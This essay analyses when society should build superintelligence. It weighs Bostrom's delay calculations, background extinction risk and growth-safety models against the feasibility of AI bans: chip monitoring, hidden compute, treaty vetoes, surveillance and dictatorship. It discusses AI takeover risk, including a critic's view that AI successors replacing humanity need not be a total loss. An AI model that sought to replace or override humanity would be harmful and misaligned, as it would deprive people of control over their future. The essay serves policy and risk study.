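If society can choose when to build AI, the best waits are short, because each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year of delay, 25 times the annual 0.1% that many people use for humanity as a whole. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, an AI risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of about nine years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to build at once. Even if a 200-year wait made AI perfectly safe, people alive today could expect to live only 49 more years on average, compared with 700 if someone built AI now at a 50% risk.

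The best wait also depends on other assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait in the 1%-a-year case rises from zero to 29 years. It falls back to zero if life after AI is also twice as good. People would also lose less by waiting if a medical breakthrough let them live just as long without AI. With that breakthrough and a discount rate of 1.5%, the best pause reaches 43 years in Bostrom's most dangerous scenario.

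He expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In his scenarios, AI risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly afterwards. The best plan is often to finish the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, repeated passes are a reason to end the pause sooner, and failures are a reason to extend it.

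The paper sets aside future generations and does not consider outcomes worse than death. As Bostrom acknowledges in a note, x can also stand for the share of people AI is expected to kill. A 97% chance that everybody dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, although humanity would survive only in the second case. Many people alive today care whether humanity survives. Bostrom does consider love for relatives, and he thinks concern for the young and the old may roughly cancel out, but that does not cover the wish for humanity to continue.

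Bostrom also draws no policy conclusion, partly because a badly designed pause could itself do harm. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. That reading is somewhat one-sided, because Bostrom recommends a pause before wide use, but he does favour speed up to that point.

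### If all future generations count

Bostrom argued in 2003 that from an impersonal standpoint, which gives weight to everyone who might ever live, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of losing the future. But the earlier calculations that justified waiting a thousand or even ten million years assume that the wait is safe.

If background risk is 1% per decade, raising p from 50% to 51% justifies a wait of only about 20 years. At 3% per decade, it justifies six and a half years. To justify a thousand-year wait, background risk would have to be below about 0.2% per century, a small fraction of Ord's 9%. Natural disasters alone could rule out a ten-million-year wait. If their annual extinction risk were at the upper limit of 1 in 870,000, a gain of one percentage point would justify waiting only about 17,000 years.

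Concern for future generations is therefore a reason to accept almost any delay that doesn't reduce safety. It removes most of the downside of waiting in Bostrom's 2026 paper, but the background risk during the wait remains.

Bostrom had planned to include an impersonal analysis in that paper but left it for future work that "might never get done". In August 2026, his website did not list such an analysis among his papers.

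### Do richer societies buy more safety?

Economists have a reason to expect the odds to improve. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to spend much on safety. Philip Trammell joined him for the later version, in which the yearly risk of catastrophe is

risk = constant × A^α × x^β

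A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people don't give up for safety. In the paper's illustration, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, and halving x cuts the risk to a quarter. A society whose technology doubles can therefore halve its risk by spending the whole gain on safety, while keeping its old standard of living.

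Richer people are more willing to make that trade, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they lose more by dying early. In the illustration, someone who consumes four times as much gets an eighth as much benefit from an extra pound. Risk rises at first, as a poor society adopts dangerous technologies, and later falls. In the simulation, risk is 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving all later dangers.

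If that were right, S(t) would never fall below 65%, so raising p from 50% to 77% would justify a wait of any length. The same willingness to pay could also raise p, because a richer society would accept slower and more expensive testing of AI.

This only partly helps the case for delay, because the improvement comes from growth. In this model, catastrophe would eventually be certain if a ban on AI stopped all technological progress while dangerous technologies remained in use. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the abstract of the 2025 version that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". But that result is about technology in general, and the 2024 paper accepts that governments may be able to delay a dangerous invention and speed up a protective one. It also finds that faster growth can increase total risk when the danger comes from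 developing a technology rather than living with it, as many people think is the case with AI.

Other critics doubt that wealth will bring safety at all. The philosopher David Thorstad, according to an online *Summary* of his paper, argued that new technology causes the worst risks, whereas in an earlier version of the model risk came from consumption. He also argued that more spending on safety might not be enough. In the 2024 model, technology can raise risk directly, which addresses his first objection, but the model still assumes that money can buy enough safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, argued that governments may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich their citizens are.

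The historical record is mixed on whether richer societies govern dangerous technology better. Flying is much safer in rich countries than in poor ones, which suggests that wealth helps prevent ordinary accidents. But Finland, one of the richest countries in the world, left the landmine treaty because it feared Russia. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who balances safety against consumption as well as possible, and they concede that bad enough policy could overturn their result. They therefore assume much of the competent governance that a long wait is supposed to produce.

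### If AI replaced humanity

One utilitarian critic objects that the usual case for delay treats an AI takeover like an asteroid strike that destroys all complex life. AIs that replaced humans might build their own civilisation, with conscious beings whose lives went well. Killing everyone alive would still be terrible, but an impartial utilitarian could not assume that the whole future had been lost. The critic concludes that the usual argument depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

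The rule can include this possibility by giving a failed AI transition a value of v, where 1 is a good outcome and 0 is an empty future:

S(t) × [p(t) + (1 − p(t)) × v] > p(0) + (1 − p(0)) × v

If p is 50% today, background risk is 1% per decade and v is 0.5, p has to reach 83% after 200 years to justify the wait, compared with 61% if v is 0. Waiting looks worse with the higher v because a nuclear war or pandemic might leave no successors at all. But v could be negative if the AIs created a great deal of suffering. If v were −0.5, p would need to reach only 54%.

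The critic grants that a utilitarian could defend delay by showing that AIs would lack consciousness or cause terrible suffering, but finds little evidence for either in the usual arguments. Being uncertain about v is also no reason to set it at 0.5. People may also openly prefer that humanity survive, as most probably do, in which case the original rule is close to what they want. The objection is strongest against those who claim to have no such preference.

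### Which inputs can history supply?

Historical evidence helps with some parts of the calculation much more than others.

| Input | What the record offers |
|---|---|
| Whether governance will be better after the wait | Thousands of years of data on state capacity, much less on detecting and correcting mistakes |
| The chance of collapse and recovery | Many regional cases but no global one |
| The risk of nuclear war | 81 years without nuclear use, which makes only the higher estimates unlikely |
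| The risk from engineered pandemics | Almost nothing |
| The chance that AI built today would go well | Nothing direct |
| How much better governance would raise that chance | Rough comparisons with boilers, aircraft and weapons |
| The value of future people, or of AI successors | Nothing |

Suppose AI goes well only if researchers know how to make it safe and governments make developers use that knowledge. If each has an independent 70% chance today, then p, the chance that AI goes well, is 49%. With a background risk of 1% per decade and no progress in research, a 200-year wait would be justified only if governance's chance of failure fell from 30% to about 14%. With a background risk of 3% per decade, even perfect governance would not justify the wait.

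If research's chance of success rose to 90%, a wait at the lower background risk would be justified even if governance's chance of success fell from 70% to 67%. At the higher background risk, governance would still have to be essentially perfect.

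## Would a world that delayed AI follow the historical pattern?

The break-even rule assumes that the society that waits faces typical risks of nuclear war and declining governance. But a society that held back advanced AI for centuries would be very unusual. In the online exchange about long delays, one participant argued that a world able to do this without a dark age or a global dictatorship could probably prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics too. If so, most of the background risk would disappear. If it fell from 1% to 0.2% per decade, for example, a 200-year wait would have to raise the chance of AI going well from 50% to only 52% to break even, instead of 61%.

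### What we could learn from a ban that lasted

The participant's reply is a selection argument, so it applies only to worlds that have passed a hard test. An example with made-up numbers shows how much we can learn from such a test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that today's world is good at long-term coordination. If it is, a ban has a 0.25% chance of breaking each year, and if it isn't, the chance is 2%. The table leaves out bans that governments lift on purpose.

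| Years since the ban began | Chance that it has held | If it has held, chance that the world coordinates well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% |
| 20 | 72% | 26% |
| 50 | 47% | 38% |
| 200 | 14% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 2% | Almost 100% |

The argument would give people living under a 200-year-old ban good reason to trust their institutions, but it gives people today little reason to expect a new ban to last. A ban started in 2026 would have only a 14% chance of lasting 200 years. Twenty years of success would be weak evidence of good coordination, because two-thirds of badly coordinated worlds would get that far too.

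Skill at one kind of agreement also doesn't guarantee skill at others. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer while nuclear arsenals were close to their peak and the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons. This shows that a world can solve one global problem while handling others recklessly, though it doesn't refute the argument, since those governments did avoid a nuclear war. A ban could also last without any skill at governing if AI proved harder to build than people expected.

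### Delays that nobody chose, and bans that weaken

The selection argument fails completely if the delay is an accident. A war over Taiwan could destroy the factories that make most advanced chips, and AI might then arrive decades late even though no government chose to wait. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects a war between the United States and China to rule out talks on restraint and increase the pressure to build AI for military advantage. Such a war could therefore delay AI and leave the world less able to handle it. A long economic stagnation might have the same effect more slowly, leaving governments poorer and with no practice in controlling the technology.

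Other bans could begin well and then weaken. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits large training runs, tracks AI chips and restricts some research. The limit on training would have to keep falling because training methods improve.

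According to the institute's *Summary* of the draft, a technical body would update the limit, but members of the treaty's council could veto its decisions. At first the council's only members would be the United States and China. The technical body's director could make emergency changes alone, but only for up to 30 days. If relations soured and one country vetoed every update, the treaty would prevent fewer dangerous projects each year, even though no country had broken or left it.

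### The two ways a ban can end

Governments would probably lift a ban when governance was strong. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have spent years solving AI safety problems, experts agree that the methods work, and a single, internationally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. A ban is more likely to fail when governance is weak, just as nuclear inspections broke down when relations between the United States and Russia collapsed.

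This difference matters for the quality of governance at the moment someone builds AI. Suppose governance competence is 100 today, and during a long ban it spends half the time at 130 and half at 80. Its average is 105, so governance has improved. In each good year, governments have a 1% chance of lifting the ban, and in each bad year it has a 2% chance of breaking. If good and bad periods alternate fairly often, about two-thirds of bans end by breaking. The average competence when a ban ends is then

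1/3 × 130 + 2/3 × 80 ≈ 97

AI development would therefore restart under slightly worse governance than today's, even though governance had improved on average. For average governance at the end of a ban to reach 100, governments would have to lift at least 40% of bans deliberately. Part of the benefit of waiting is that governments can choose a good moment to lift the ban, and they lose that benefit if the ban breaks down.

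It can be hard to tell whether a delay ended by deliberate decision or by breakdown. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to either keep the treaty and risk a secret project succeeding, or end it and risk building superintelligence themselves. Ending it out of fear would be a deliberate decision, but the conditions would resemble those of a breakdown. Strong governments could also lift a ban too early under pressure from companies. Bostrom warns of a third possibility, that a pause meant to be short becomes permanent and nobody ever gets the benefits of superintelligence.

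A broken ban could also leave the world worse off than before. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a deal between the United States and China. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said that if such a deal collapsed, the race might resume with 10 to 100 times as much computing power. AI would then improve faster than it would have without the deal. The plan therefore calls for countries to respond to a collapse by destroying the data centres built since the deal. That would be hard to arrange, because each country would have to give up computing power just as it stopped trusting the other.

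### Cheaper computing

AI is becoming easier to build each year far faster than any technology covered by an earlier ban. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. He thinks governments could reverse some setbacks, such as a country's refusal to admit inspectors, but could almost never reverse the discovery of better training methods or the release of a dangerous model, since anyone can copy software.

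Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today. One chip will be enough once better methods and better chips have together made training 10,000 times more efficient. The table shows how slowly efficiency must improve for a ban to expire before one chip is enough.

| Length of the ban | Fastest yearly improvement it could tolerate |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 58% |
| 50 years | 20% |
| 200 years | 4.7% |
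| 1,000 years | 0.9% |

If efficiency tripled every year, the low end of Barnett's range, the ban could last little more than eight years. It would probably fail sooner, because a few hundred hidden chips could be enough for a banned training run long before a single chip was. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies detecting hidden computing capacity as the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the limit on training falls.

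Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on better methods for this reason, though they dislike the idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which would make it easier to monitor. Physical limits might also slow the improvement of chips. But governments would still have to hold progress below 5% a year for about eight generations to keep a 200-year ban enforceable in this way.

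Growing computing power can weaken a pause even if nobody discovers a better method. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue to add computing power, which doubles every six months. At the start, the rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need less than six, so the leader would have less time to discover the cheating and respond. Faster detection costs more, and the pause stops being worthwhile once the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

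In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. These figures depend on illustrative inputs and are not forecasts. The example also suggests a remedy, which is to stop adding chips. Scher and colleagues note that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. But people would also lose much of the AI they already use, which would make the ban far less popular.

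### Surveillance and dictatorship

Inspecting data centres would not be enough if people could train dangerous AI at home. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that if such a technology were easy to use, police would need to be able to stop almost anyone before they acted. If states had strong reasons to use it, some form of global governance would have to restrain them.

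To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He does not claim that the urn contains a black ball, and he doesn't recommend the system all things considered. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government controlled by people with a harmful ideology might never permit an alternative.

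One critic replied that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk, because to stay in power it would crush dissent, suppress inventions that might strengthen its opponents, and develop dangerous weapons and AI for its own use. The critic preferred technical antidotes, such as vaccines against engineered germs, and argued that faster progress would bring them sooner. Commenters objected that an antidote does little good until people everywhere have it, and that extreme surveillance might be needed only temporarily. The critic answered that a temporary surveillance state is safe only if people can reliably take its powers back.

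Nobody has shown how to give a state the power to enforce a ban on a technology while keeping it from abusing that power, and the problem could be especially serious for AI. A state that kept everyone else from building AI would have a strong reason to build it in secret and use it to stay in power permanently. But a ban would not require a police state at first. As long as training takes thousands of chips, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres and a fairly small group of researchers.

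Scher and colleagues also argue that racing to superintelligence carries the greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This is a good argument for a short ban but a weaker one for a long ban, because the authorities would have to watch more people as computing became cheaper.

A dictatorship would also undermine the selection argument. It could enforce a ban for centuries through fear, without getting better at admitting mistakes or cooperating with others. Officials would have reasons to hide bad news from their superiors, as they did during the Great Leap Forward. After 200 years, such a government might enforce bans far better than today's governments do but be worse at deciding when and how to build AI.

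### Limited AI and more intelligent people

Governments might also learn much faster during a delay than they did in the past. AI 2040 places the pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems can already do the work of top human experts. Kokotajlo expects human thinking to limit the speed of social change, but he also expects AI assistants that think 100 times faster to speed it up. A regulator with such assistants could check every inspection report and search a draft law for thousands of possible loopholes. If this worked, governance might improve more in 20 years than it did in a typical past century.

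The same systems could make politics less stable. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, although government payments and cheap goods make nearly everyone rich. According to structural-demographic theory, many past upheavals were caused by ambitious people who could not find suitable posts, and income alone would not satisfy their wish for status. AI good enough to reform a government might also automate AI research, which Barnett warns would make limits on human researchers much less effective. The most useful assistants could therefore be among the hardest to permit under a ban.

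Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hope people themselves will become more capable. Bostrom reports that they want a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour eventually building superintelligence, after a very long delay and with the help of a team of genetically engineered geniuses. Even if parents could have such children in 2030, most of the children would not begin research careers until the 2050s. Current methods also offer small gains. In 2019 the geneticist Shai Carmi and his colleagues estimated that choosing among a couple's embryos by their genes would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points. Larger gains would probably require editing many genes at once, and many countries ban heritable editing.

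Greater intelligence would probably help researchers learn how to make AI safe. Its effect on governance is less certain, because able officials can hold harmful beliefs, as Charles Trevelyan did during the Irish famine. Very intelligent people could also invent better ways to train AI or get around the ban. A few decades of enhancement might improve research much more than politics, unless many voters and officials benefited from it too.

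### Rebuilding after a collapse

If civilisation collapsed during the delay, AI might still be built centuries later, by people who had inherited few of today's institutions. Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* that even a very severe disaster would probably not end civilisation for good. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans without destroying European civilisation, and civilisation arose independently in several parts of the world. Survivors would also have crops, metals and written knowledge that the first farmers lacked.

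In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill is similarly optimistic about recovery, even after a disaster that killed 99% of people. He does worry that a society starting again might struggle to industrialise if earlier generations had burned the most accessible coal. He is less confident that moral progress would happen again, because he argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable and depended on particular campaigns. If he is right, a civilisation could recover its science and industry without recovering today's moral standards.

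Luke Kemp gives a more hopeful account of life after some past collapses. People in parts of western Europe grew taller after the fall of Rome, for example, which suggests they ate better or suffered less disease. But he expects a modern global collapse to be much worse than most earlier ones, because states now have nuclear weapons and few people know how to grow their own food.

Ord and MacAskill mainly discuss whether people would rebuild an advanced civilisation, and Kemp mainly discusses how ordinary people live when a state disappears, so their views are compatible. Kemp's account is some comfort about life during a delay, but we can learn little from it about who would eventually build AI. Making advanced chips takes large industries, so by the time people could build AI, there would probably be powerful states again, perhaps competing with one another.

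States rebuilt after a collapse could also inherit dangerous knowledge. In a thought experiment about a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from common materials, Bostrom points out that survivors of a collapse would remember the method and pass it on. If they forgot it, later physicists would rediscover it. Survivors might also pass on warnings about AI, but warnings are much easier to ignore than an inspectorate. The selection argument is persuasive when a world has chosen to delay AI, but nobody would have made that choice in the rebuilt world.

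### From 20 years to 1,000

Over a 20-year ban, the design of the agreement matters most. Governments need cheap monitoring, limits they can update, and a plan for the extra computing power if the deal fails. Limited AI could improve governance considerably in that time. The selection argument adds almost nothing, and people conceived after the ban began would have little influence before it ended.

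Over a 50-year delay, the main question is whether governments can stop dangerous AI from becoming cheap enough for small groups to build. If they can't, they will have to choose between intrusive surveillance and an unenforced ban. If genetic enhancement developed quickly, the first enhanced researchers could be at work before the delay ended.

Over 200 years, politics matters more than any monitoring method. The outcome would depend heavily on whether governments lifted the ban or let it fail. If the ban lasted without a dictatorship, the selection argument would be strong, and people would have good reason to expect better governance than today's. The difficulty is making it last, since bans that failed earlier would tend to fail in bad periods.

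Over 1,000 years, the main scenarios are collapse, recovery and permanent dictatorship. Deliberately delaying AI that long would require tight control of technology and a political order more durable than almost any in history. In most worlds that still lacked advanced AI after a millennium, something other than a treaty would probably have interrupted progress.
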